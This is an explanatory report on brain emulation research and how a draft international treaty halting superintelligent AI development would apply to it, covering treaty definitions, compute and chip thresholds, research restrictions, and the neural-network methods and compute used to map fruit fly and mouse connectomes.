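# Separating permitted brain emulation research from prohibited AI development

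## Brain emulation, and why a halt on AI needs a boundary around it

Brain emulation is the effort to build a computer model of a brain that behaves as the brain does, and for the same reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) requires such a model to match the brain's internal chain of causes and effects at a chosen level of detail, as well as its behaviour. Current projects deal mostly with worms, fruit flies and young zebrafish. A human emulation is decades off even on optimistic estimates.

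Brain emulation matters to AI policy because some people who want governments to halt AI development also want emulation research to continue. A halt here means a legally binding stop on advancing general AI capabilities, whether one country imposes it or many agree to it. None exists as of December 2026. Emulation researchers train neural networks, run them on the same kinds of chips that AI companies use, and fit their brain models with much the same mathematics, so a carelessly drafted ban would close their laboratories. If the ban exempts emulation research too loosely, AI developers could use the exemption to continue their own work.

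### Neurons, networks and training

A neuron is a cell that sends short electrical pulses, or spikes, to other neurons through contact points called synapses. A synapse can be strong or weak, and it can excite or quiet the receiving cell. Synapses change with use, and this plasticity is how a brain learns and remembers. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, an adult fruit fly about 140,000, a mouse about 70 million and a human about 86 billion, according to the web edition of Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

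An artificial neural network takes its name from this arrangement and very little of its biology. Each unit receives numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The weights w and the constant b are the network's parameters, and training is the process that sets them. The developer runs the network on an example and measures its error E. Backpropagation then computes how much E would change if each parameter changed slightly, and the training program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

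w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

where η is the size of the step. Developers repeat this over enormous numbers of examples. Each multiplication or addition along the way is one FLOP, and the total number of FLOP that a training run consumes is the usual measure of its size. AI that developers design and train in this way from scratch, without copying a particular brain, is de novo AI.

### How researchers build an emulation

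The work has three steps: recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring and building the model.

Recording neural activity requires a living animal. Researchers either insert electrodes, which pick up spikes directly, or genetically alter the neurons to glow when active and then film them through a microscope. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off and watch how the rest respond. Such experiments show which neurons drive which others, and researchers often can't tell this from recordings alone.

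Mapping the wiring destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software, now mostly neural networks, divides the images into separate cells, which is called segmentation. People then proofread the result, looking for places where the software has split one neuron into pieces or merged two into one. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), an essay by the survey's project lead, reports that proofreading can take 40 hours or more for a single mouse neuron. The finished map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses, is called a connectome.

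To build the model, researchers write an equation for each neuron and link the equations according to the connectome. The simplest equations add up incoming signals and fire a spike at a threshold, while the most detailed follow individual ion channels in the cell membrane. Both kinds need many values that the connectome doesn't provide, such as how strongly a given synapse acts or how fast a neuron recovers after firing. These unmeasured values are called free parameters. Researchers set them by running the model, comparing its output with the recordings and adjusting the values until the two agree. Zanichelli and colleagues list software with automatic differentiation, the technique that backpropagation relies on, among the field's main recent advances.

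So this last step can look very much like AI training, and the procedure may be identical. But the target and starting point differ. The fitting reduces the difference between the model's activity and a real brain's, instead of reducing failure at a task, and the measured wiring limits what the fitting can change.

Zanichelli and colleagues use "simulation" for a model that matches only the brain's outputs, and they illustrate how this differs from emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model would pick up the writer's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one, because the diary holds too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. These terms are not used consistently. Schons told the Allen Institute,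 a research nonprofit in Seattle that published an article on the survey in May 2026, that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, but he writes in his own essay that they are not, because their architecture differs from the brain's.

The minimum standard for an emulation is also unsettled. In the web edition, Zanichelli and colleagues require nearly all of the brain's neurons, an accurate connectome, a diversity of cell types, at least a simple spiking model of each neuron, and a time resolution fine enough to follow spikes. They do not require learning. Schons does, along with hormones and some non-neuronal cells, and he adds that no existing model has every component he names. An exemption that required everything on his list would therefore cover no existing model. Using the shorter list could allow models with fixed synapses, which are less worrying as AI because they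 cannot learn anything new.

### Where the field stands

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even counting those in neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software.

Mapping has advanced the furthest. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Several teams have completed insect-scale maps. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the newest, which covers the brain and nerve cord of an adult male fly and contains more than 166,000 neurons.

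No mouse connectome exists. The largest mapped piece of mouse brain that Zanichelli and colleagues could cite in 2025 was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole brain. It contained some 120,000 neurons, of which people had proofread only a small fraction. In a similar piece of human cortex, researchers had fully proofread 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

The bottleneck is data, especially recordings of brain activity. Nobody has recorded a whole brain at the level of single cells in any animal, which the survey defines as capturing at least 90% of its neurons. The best recordings cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of the worm's nervous system. They last minutes to hours and typically capture between one and 30 images a second, too slow to catch individual spikes in many neurons. Recordings and wiring from the same animal are rarer still, and passive recordings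 often don't contain enough information to determine a model's free parameters. More computing power would not fix this. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 GPUs, chips also used to train AI. As Schons recounts, they had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan a million times too coarse to show cells. They gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses, and the model still ran at 1/120th of natural speed.

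Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years. His optimistic estimate for a human brain is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, though he allows that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He expects the first human emulation to be generic, built from many people's data and without any particular person's memories or character.

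### The hope that a halt would give emulation time

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, have argued for halting this use. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) adopted the goal of an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and said that regulators may be unable to tell when it is safe to end the halt. To avoid this problem, Soares proposes that researchers give up on de novo general AI and pursue human brain emulation or the enhancement of human intelligence, where he thinks the risks are far lower and success is much easier to recognise. Both men think that people at their present level of ability should not attempt alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its builders intend. They would rather leave it to enhanced humans, such as people whose brains have been emulated.

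The website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains the reasoning in more detail. Under the heading *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they argue that humans already have roughly the right motives, so a modestly smarter human is far safer to create than an alien mind. The enhanced researchers might then need years or decades, so the halt has to come first. They call the plan's chances "very uncertain" and offer it as one option among several. They mostly discuss biological routes there, such as genetic engineering, so the book's material supports emulation less than the 2024 update does.

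Sceptics doubt that emulation would help at all. Their main objection is that general AI looks years away and human emulation decades away, so emulation would arrive after the decisions it was meant to inform. They also object to the cost. Schons estimates that a human-scale simulation with even the simplest neurons would need about 20,000 GPUs, so at a rental price of two dollars per GPU-hour, one emulated person would cost $40,000 an hour. Sceptics also question whether an emulation would deserve more trust than an AI, since drugs and small genetic differences noticeably alter human character, and small errors in the model might do the same. Schons himself entered the field hoping it would make AI safer, but writes that he is now less certain because AI is moving so fast.

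Only a very long halt would answer the timing objection. On Schons's dates, it would have to last more than 20 years if things went well, and into the second half of the century or beyond if they did not. Even then, the first emulation would be of a generic brain, while the plan needs emulations of particular people whom others have reason to trust, made more intelligent. The case for emulation during a halt is therefore weaker than the case for the halt itself, and one can accept the halt without accepting emulation. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves invite people who reject enhancement to join them in calling for AI development to stop.

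### Where a boundary would have to run

Governments have so far only made proposals, so any statement about what a halt would permit is based on drafts. In September 2026, US lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). On the same day, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, was still asking governments to act. Two months later, the head of the United Nations urged states to put safeguards in place within a year (Euronews, 2026, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*).

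Those drafts will have to address both emulation's dependence on AI and the possibility that emulation research will advance AI. Zanichelli and colleagues consider continued improvement in automated segmentation and proofreading essential for reaching mammalian brains, so a halt that froze these AI tools would slow the research it was supposed to allow time for. Among the benefits the Allen Institute expects from the field is more accurate AI that learns more efficiently. In a footnote to *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another page of the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a half-understood account of how brains store thoughts could inspire AI researchers before the biologists finished their work. That would turn brain science into capability research, meaning work that makes general AI more able or cheaper.

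Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* (2026) reported that soon after the male fruit fly's connectome was released, software engineers had it playing the video game Doom, and that a model of its neurons could also play Super Mario 64. These uses are harmless, but the same connectome file can serve both a neuroscientist testing how flies see and an engineer looking for a better game-playing network.

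The hardware also doesn't distinguish brain emulation from AI development. By Schons's figures, a human-scale emulation would need about 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP per day. From outside, the building would look like any large AI data centre.

Anyone who wants both a halt on AI and continued emulation research faces three questions. Which parts of emulation research could the halt permit, given that it ranges from tracing cells in images to running, and perhaps editing, a human mind? How could a regulator tell a permitted project from an AI project labelled as emulation? And what happened in other fields, such as embryo research, whaling and chemical weapons, where the law has allowed some research alongside a ban?

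## A draft treaty applied to an emulation project

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft of the kind of agreement that could bring about a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, described as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and the team thinks the restrictions may have to last for decades. The United States and China would govern the agreement, and other countries would join. The team calls its numbers guesses that need further study, but the text is specific enough that an emulation laboratory's lawyer could work out from it what the laboratory could still do.

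Neither the articles nor the commentary of the draft treaty deal with brain emulation or uploading. The word "emulates" appears once, in a note comparing the agreement's governing council with a board in the nuclear non-proliferation system. Emulation is also missing from the authors' list of what the world should work on during the halt, which covers AI alignment, economic and political disruption, misuse, and concentration of power, though they add that the list could change. The gap is surprising because Soares, who had proposed pursuing emulation, gave feedback on earlier versions of the draft. Without a clause of its own, an emulation project would fall under the general rules.

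### What counts as AI, and as training

Article II defines AI as "a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning", or action in the physical, social or digital world. The definition includes systems that cope with unpredictable conditions or improve with experience.

This definition depends on what a system does, not on whether engineers invented the design or copied it from a brain. A human emulation would clearly qualify, and an emulated fly that steers a simulated body towards food most likely would too. The lawyer's best case is a model of a small piece of visual cortex that only reproduces recorded activity, because such a model arguably performs no task. But that argument gets weaker as the science improves, because an emulation succeeds only if it can do what the original brain did.

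The same article defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" using gradients or other search or learning methods. The authors describe parameters as specifications of how information travels through a neural network, and synapse strengths in a brain model fit that description. So researchers who use backpropagation to set the free parameters of a connectome-constrained network (a model that takes its wiring from a connectome) are carrying out a training run if the model counts as AI. The definition would also cover an evolutionary search, which tries random variations and keeps the best.

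Two common activities, copying measured values into a model and running a finished model whose synapses stay fixed, seem to fall outside the definition because neither optimises anything. If the synapses can change while the model runs, it is much less clear whether the definition applies, and it might even cover an emulated person forming a memory.

Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI is "possibly too broad", and they would like to exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers and image recognition. That exclusion would help with segmentation, which is a kind of image recognition, but not with emulation itself. They chose broad wording because they expect AI to change. If a ban covered only machine learning, they argue, researchers might continue towards superintelligence with some other kind of AI. This reasoning is a problem for an emulation laboratory, because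 a working brain model is a good example of a machine intelligence that someone might build without machine learning. A blanket exemption for emulation could therefore open the loophole that the broad wording is meant to close.

Under Article II, any AI development that exceeds the training limits without explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so the laboratory's good intentions would not help it either.

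### How much training the laboratory could do

Article IV sorts training runs by the total number of FLOP they use:

- **Below 10²² FLOP**, a laboratory needs no approval.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP**, it must report the run in advance to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical agency, and give the agency's staff access to all its code and data. US and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing.
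- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP**, training is illegal.

The upper limit is low by the standards of the AI industry. The Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier when the authors were writing, took about three times as much compute to train.

Scaling down Schons's figure for a human-scale model, 10¹⁹ FLOP per simulated second, by the number of neurons shows roughly what these limits would mean for emulation. The method is crude because neurons in different species have different numbers of synapses, but the gaps between the results are so large that this hardly matters.

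| Brain | FLOP per simulated second | Simulated time that uses 10²² FLOP | Simulated time that uses 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| Mouse | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 14 days | 4 years |
| Human | 10¹⁹ | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

These figures cover only running the model forwards. Backpropagation also works backwards through it, which roughly triples the computation, and fitting requires many passes through the same recording. With an hour-long recording of a human brain, researchers could make about nine passes before they reached the banned level of computation, and fitting usually takes far more. So fly models could be fitted freely, mouse models would often need approval, and fitting a whole human model would be illegal without special permission.

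A laboratory might get around this by fitting many small circuits separately, each below 10²² FLOP, and then joining them. The draft defers questions like whether inspectors should add up such runs. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that the rules for counting FLOP still need work.

The draft treaty could also disadvantage laboratories that start early. Article IV sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, meaning training that follows a model's initial training, and Article II treats all further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. The rule is intended to prevent large modifications to existing language models, because by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these were freely available. Read literally, though,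 it would give a laboratory that had built its brain model before the agreement only a tenth of the allowance of a laboratory that started afterwards. The lower limit might also apply whenever a laboratory refitted a newer model to fresh recordings.

Runs in the monitored band may use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist. MIRI explains that the list would likely include algorithms that existed before the agreement took effect, and that inspectors would treat later inventions as evidence of illegal research. Ordinary backpropagation would presumably be on the list. But if a laboratory discovered during the halt how mouse synapses adjust themselves, that rule would not be on it, so the laboratory could use the rule in its mouse model only in runs below 10²² FLOP until the Coalition Technical Body approved it. An emulation project would have this problem more often as it learned more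 about real brains.

The main exception to the limits is Article IV(4), which lets the Coalition Technical Body authorise carve-outs, activities that the ban expressly permits. A carve-out could allow supervised runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, or create a presumption that runs in the monitored band will be approved. The article lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples, along with other activities that the agency's Director-General considers safe. A team modelling epilepsy might apply under medical technology. A human emulation would probably need the Director-General to consider it safe.

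That is a weak position, because the article gives no test of safety, no right to a decision and no appeal. The United States or China could also veto any carve-out. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, required two-thirds of a fifteen-member council to approve carve-outs, so no single country could block one.

### How many chips it could keep

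Under Article V, any set of AI chips with a computing capacity above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared and monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The authors chose this number to fit the training limits. They calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore do small experiments but would struggle to do anything prohibited.

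MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Many neuroscience groups would therefore be close to the threshold, and some could cross it by accident. Chips in the same place count together even if no cable connects them. One example of a covered cluster is three servers of eight H100s each in one building, so three departments that share a building and have one such server each would have to declare them.

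Scaling Schons's estimate of 20,000 GPUs for a human-scale model, again by neuron count, gives about 16 for a mouse. If those are roughly H100-class chips, a laboratory could run a fly emulation on its own equipment, a mouse emulation would be at the limit, and a human emulation would exceed it more than a thousandfold. The limit could also fall, since the published commentary mentions eight chips as a possible revision. Scher (2025) put the limit at eight in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, three months before the draft appeared.

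Exceeding the limit wouldn't make a project illegal. The laboratory could move its chips to a monitored data centre, where it would still own them and could use them remotely, as many researchers already do with rented machines. The main drawback would be the monitoring, which could be intrusive if the data came from human patients.

### Restricted research

Limits on computing alone would not halt AI progress, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The transformer architecture behind today's language models was alone worth about two years of such progress. They also worry that other approaches to AI could need far less computing than current ones. Article VIII therefore restricts certain research directly, even if it involves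 only the small training runs that are otherwise allowed.

The article lists four kinds of restricted research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or cut the computing it needs
- ways of spreading training across many sites or otherwise avoiding the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

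An emulation project could come under the first heading if it discovered how brains learn from so few examples, and under the last if it designed chips to run brain models cheaply. Calling such a chip a neuroscience instrument might not exempt it, because the definition of AI chips can extend to hardware built for other purposes that could be repurposed for AI. This matters because cheaper hardware is one of the things the field most needs, given the cost of running a human emulation.

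The draft treaty exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, provided that it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities toward ASI levels" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). A fly model built to find out how flies see should satisfy both conditions. A human emulation would struggle to satisfy the first, because it is meant to reproduce general cognition. On the second, supporters could argue that copying an ordinary human mind brings nobody closer to superintelligence, because such minds already exist. That argument is reasonable for a generic emulation running at human speed, but it fails for the enhanced emulations that Soares has in mind.

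A division of the Coalition Technical Body would classify each restricted activity as Controlled or Banned. Controlled research could continue, but the laboratory's government would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Nobody could carry out Banned research, and countries could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The draft has no criteria for choosing between the two classes, but researchers could ask the division for a ruling. It would be sensible for an emulation project to do so before hiring anyone.

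Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the agreement "keeps the door open" to restricting other AI paradigms that seem likely to lead to superintelligence. Their examples are connectomics (the mapping of neural connections), brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms, and GOFAI, the rule-based programming that dominated early AI. Connectomics is not restricted now, but the drafters regard it as a possible route to superintelligence. Their reason appears elsewhere in the commentary, where they point out that current AI needs much more data than humans do and infer that far better algorithms must be possible. Their evidence for those algorithms is the human brain, and emulation researchers are trying to find out how it works.

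The earlier draft, from If Anyone Builds It, was stricter. It restricted all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, with no exemption for specific applications, so it would have restricted connectomics from the first day if connectomics counts as an AI paradigm. The November text is clearly better for emulation, but the details remain unsettled. By September 2026, MIRI had listed follow-up posts on its governance blog about training thresholds, covert projects and countries outside the agreement, but none about how to apply Article VIII.

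Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". Some critics think the restrictions would do too much harm, since alignment researchers also need to invent methods and test them on capable models. Others think the approach might not do enough. If superintelligence turned out to need only 10²⁰ FLOP, 16 H100s could supply that in under two hours, and no realistic inspection of chips could prevent it. If the second group is right, research restrictions matter more, and emulation research becomes harder to permit. The less computing a dangerous AI needs, the more its creation depends on knowing the right algorithm, and the less safe it is to let researchers look for one in the brain.

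### Who can move the boundary

A legal laboratory could become illegal overnight. If the Director-General thinks that waiting would create a security risk, he or she can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that must be declared, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approves it by consensus.

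The rules for slower changes are less clear. Article VIII lets the research division modify the definition of restricted research "in accordance with the process described in Article III". But Article III lists the articles whose technical details the agency may propose to change, and the list omits Article VIII, although the earlier draft included it. The omission may be a drafting error, but until it was corrected, an emulation laboratory could not be sure whether a permanent restriction on connectomics would need only a technical decision or a formal amendment.

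Adding an explicit emulation clause to the articles would require an amendment, which both Council members would have to accept. Other countries could recommend one, but the Council could ignore the recommendation. A review conference would meet after three years and every three years after that.

The draft treaty's rules are meant to tighten quickly because AI can advance suddenly. A month's interruption might be tolerable for an AI product with a short life. But an emulation project would have to plan for 20 years or more, keep animals alive for recordings and raise billions of dollars, while one official could suspend part of its work without notice. Even if nobody used this power, it would deter investors.

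### Three ways to design a ban

Much of this difficulty arises because the draft combines three kinds of ban. Each could be used on its own, and each would treat emulation differently.

One approach is to ban an outcome. In the conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues cite a statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Article I of their draft similarly prohibits development "by any means". Such a ban would not cover emulations of flies, mice or even ordinary humans. It would apply to an emulation only if someone had enhanced it far beyond human ability or was trying to.

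But this design would leave AI developers alone for just as long. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues against it on legal grounds. If the law defines the forbidden AI as whatever could cause human extinction, a court can't establish that a system meets the definition until it is too late. The essay recommends precise limits on the steps that lead to such a system, as in nuclear treaties, and liability that doesn't depend on intent. Both would make the law more predictable for an emulation laboratory, but liability regardless of intent would also take away its main defence, that it was trying to do something else.

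A ban based on compute, such as Article IV on its own, provides that precision. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Training compute is easier to measure in advance, and inspectors can check it without deciding whether a project counts as emulation. On the figures above, such a ban would leave insect emulation unrestricted but block human emulation.

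This is nearly backwards. A human emulation needs enormous amounts of computing because a human brain is large, which has little to do with whether it is dangerous, while a small team could discover a powerful learning rule in a fly without coming near the limit. The mismatch would get worse with time, because better algorithms would reduce the computing that AI developers need but not the size of the brain being emulated. If AI algorithms kept improving threefold a year despite the halt, regulators would have to cut the 10²² threshold to about 4 × 10¹⁹ after five years to keep the same protection. At that level, even a month of simulated fly activity would need approval. The actual rate may be much higher. A December 2025 post by MIRI suggested that the computing needed to catch up with existing models might be falling 60-fold a year.

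The remaining design bans research by topic, and its effect on emulation depends on the wording. The If Anyone Builds It draft restricts all other AI paradigms, which could cover someone working out a theory of synapses on paper. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the legal research organisation LawAI, proposes a much narrower ban, in which China would prohibit recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI) in return for equal access to the world's chips. That ban would barely affect emulation for now, but it would become relevant if a laboratory used AI agents to invent new training methods, or if emulated scientists began to improve their own software.

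Of the three designs, a narrow ban by topic is the best for emulation because it can target the research that makes general AI more capable and leave the rest of neuroscience alone. It is also the hardest to enforce, because inspectors would have to judge what a piece of research is for, which is harder than counting chips. Scher calls checking compliance with a research ban one of the weak points of the plan.

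MIRI combines the designs, which makes it harder for AI developers to find a gap but also means that an emulation project needs more than one permission. The carve-outs in Article IV(4) apply to training runs and do not exempt a laboratory from the chip rules in Article V or the research restrictions in Article VIII. Under the current text, a team fitting a whole human brain model would need a carve-out for the training, space in a monitored data centre, and a ruling that its research was either unrestricted or merely Controlled. The Director-General could withdraw that ruling at very short notice.

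## Neural networks that trace neurons in brain images

Emulation research relies most heavily on neural networks when it maps a brain's wiring. These networks have the narrow task of deciding which points in a microscope image belong to the same cell, so they should be the easiest part of the field to permit during a halt. But running them over a whole mammalian brain takes enormous computing power, and researchers have begun testing general AI models on the checking that people do now.

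### From microscope images to a map

The male fruit fly connectome, published in *Cell* in September 2026, shows how the process works. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team dissected hundreds of five-day-old flies, X-rayed the 44 most promising nervous systems and chose one. They used a heated knife to cut it into 66 slabs, each 20 micrometres thick. Seven electron microscopes then imaged the slabs over a year, with an ion beam milling eight nanometres off a slab's face between images. This produced 160 trillion voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels.

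Alignment then puts the slabs back together so that each nerve fibre continues from one slab into the next. The hardest join was at the neck, where the brain and the nerve cord met at an angle of about 25 degrees. The team marked the cut surface partly by hand and wrote code that bent the two volumes to fit. They made the bending fade with distance from the cut because people had already started proofreading the brain.

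Segmentation networks then divided the volume into roughly 90 million pieces. To find synapses, a separate network detected T-bars, the structures where a fly neuron releases its chemical signal, and another detected the receiving sites opposite them. In 114 small cubes that people had labelled, the networks generally found more than 80% of the T-bars and more than 70% of the complete synapses. They did badly at first in the lamina, a part of the visual system where some T-bars look different, so the team retrained the detector on examples from there. Another network estimated from the images which chemical each synapse uses. This matters for emulation because the chemical helps to show whether a synapse excites or quiets the receiving cell.

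### How a flood-filling network follows one neuron

Earlier segmentation software marked the likely boundaries between cells and then grouped the voxels inside them. This often caused errors because the network that drew the boundaries was not trained to account for how the grouping program would use them. *Flood-Filling Networks* (Januszewski, Maitin-Shepard and colleagues, 2016) replaced both steps with a single network that traces one object at a time. Google's later versions of this network produced the fly segmentation.

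The network sees a block of 33 × 33 × 17 voxels. Along with the image, it receives a mask, which gives the current probability that each voxel belongs to the neuron it is tracing. At the start the mask contains a single seed voxel, which the program places as far as it can from anything resembling a cell boundary. The tracing then goes as follows:

1. The network extends the mask as far as the neuron seems to reach within the block, and the program copies the result onto a canvas covering the whole volume.
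2. The program checks the mask eight voxels from the centre in each sideways direction and four voxels away in depth. Wherever the probability reaches 0.9, it adds that location to a queue.
3. It moves the block to the next location in the queue and runs the network again, starting from the mask already on the canvas.
4. When the queue is empty, the neuron is finished, and the program plants a seed somewhere else.

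An extra rule prevents later passes from raising a voxel's probability once it has fallen below one half. This causes more split errors but fewer merge errors, which developers generally prefer because merges take people longer to repair.

To train the network, the team had people label every neuron in 33 small blocks of a zebra finch's brain. For each voxel, the label m is 0.95 if the voxel belongs to the chosen neuron and 0.05 if it doesn't, and v is the probability that the network gives. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce

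E = −Σ [m log v + (1 − m) log(1 − v)]

where the sum runs over all the voxels in the block. E is smallest when every v equals its m. This is ordinary supervised training, and what the network learns from it is where cells end.

### Correcting the mistakes

People still have to find and repair the errors. For the male fly, this took 29 proofreaders three years, which Berg and colleagues put at 44 person-years of work. The proofreaders first attached cell bodies to their main fibres and cut apart the worst merges. Then they joined the large pieces into recognisable neurons and moved on to smaller pieces. In "focused merging", the software selected two adjacent pieces and a proofreader decided whether they belonged together. "Orphan linking" took longer because the proofreader started from a loose fragment and had to search for its neuron.

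The proofreaders examined fragments with at least 100 synaptic connections, or 50 in some regions, and left 84.6 million mostly tiny fragments unattached. The map is finished by the field's standards, yet only 40.1% of the detected connections have a traced neuron at both ends. The published totals are consistent with this. The software predicted about 300 million synapses, while *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) counts 125 million connections in the map. Anyone building an emulation from it has to assume that the missing connections resemble the traced ones. However, more proofreading may not always be worth the money. *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple measures of the whole network stabilize predictably as edits accumulate, which gives a team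 a way to judge when to stop.

Proofreaders' decisions are good training data. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on 40,000 focused-merge decisions from the male fly and tested it on 20,000 others. If people had checked only the pairs the network scored highest, they could have made 90% of the correct merges with 20% of the work. The team then ran it on about a million orphan fragments that nobody would otherwise have looked at. It attached 200,000 of them without human review, at an expected error rate below 3%, based on a sample of 2,000 that proofreaders checked. That saved about four person-years of work, but it raised the share of completed connections by only 1.3 percentage points because the fragments were small.

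A mouse brain has about 400 times as many neurons as the fly's nervous system, and its axons, the long fibres that carry signals away from a neuron, can run for many millimetres. Google's newest reconstruction system, PATHFINDER, is meant for such brains. It starts with pieces of neurons that are deliberately too small, so most of the remaining work is deciding which to join. For each possible join, a classifier called SHAPE examines points on the surface of the combined piece and scores how likely the piece is to be part of a real neuron. Two axons wrongly joined where they touch tend to make a shape that no single axon would have. PATHFINDER then searches for the best overall set of joins.

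PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier system when tracing all the axons in a block of mouse cortex. Its developers estimate that this would make proofreading a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster. Results from another laboratory suggest that the tenfold figure is realistic. *Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs* (2025) reports an average of 108 micrometres of axon between errors in a different part of the mouse brain, compared with about 1.3 millimetres for PATHFINDER. This comparison is rough because the tissue differed and the two teams may have counted errors differently. The 84-fold gain is less certain because it is a best case extrapolated from one small block.

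SHAPE learns from proofread axons, which are scarce, and from artificial bad joins between them. *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a second network to generate more examples. It starts with a random cloud of 8,192 points and gradually moves them into the shape of a neuron fragment. The team used it only to make bad joins, which are still valid examples when the imitation is flawed, because a flawed imitation of a healthy axon would teach SHAPE something false. Replacing 10% of the real bad joins with synthetic ones reduced errors by 4.4%, from 0.7947 to 0.7595 per millimetre. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) attributes most of the gain to fewer merges. Larger shares of synthetic data made the classifier worse than using none, so the method still needs real neurons that people have proofread.

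The team estimates that MoGen would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain:

300,000 ÷ 84 × 0.044 ≈ 157

The 300,000 person-years are the lower end of a 2023 estimate for proofreading a mouse brain without PATHFINDER, so the saving is only as reliable as that estimate and the 84-fold gain. At 2,000 hours a year and the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues give for outsourced proofreaders, that labour would cost $6 billion. Dividing by 84 reduces this to about $70 million. A halt that froze segmentation research along with general AI could forgo savings on this scale. Further improvements would also be valuable, because the remaining 3,600 or so person-years are still some 80 times the labour that went into the male fly.

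### Computing for training, and for a whole brain

Few connectomics papers report how long their training took. Rieger and colleagues do: a full training run of MoGen lasted about three weeks on 16 Nvidia A100 chips. Nvidia rates the A100 at 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the arithmetic usual for AI. Real programs use only part of that speed, and 40% is a fairly generous assumption. Three weeks is 1.8 × 10⁶ seconds, so:

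16 chips × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 1.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is about a third of the 10²² FLOP at which the draft treaty starts to require approval, and less than a two-hundredth of the 10²⁴ ceiling. Even at 100% utilisation, the run would stay just under 10²². The chips are equivalent to about five H100s, so the laboratory wouldn't have to declare them either. MoGen supplies training data for the reconstruction system and doesn't trace neurons itself, but SHAPE also trained on 16 A100s. The original flood-filling network used 32 older, much weaker K40 chips, which would have needed about two years at full speed to reach 10²² FLOP.

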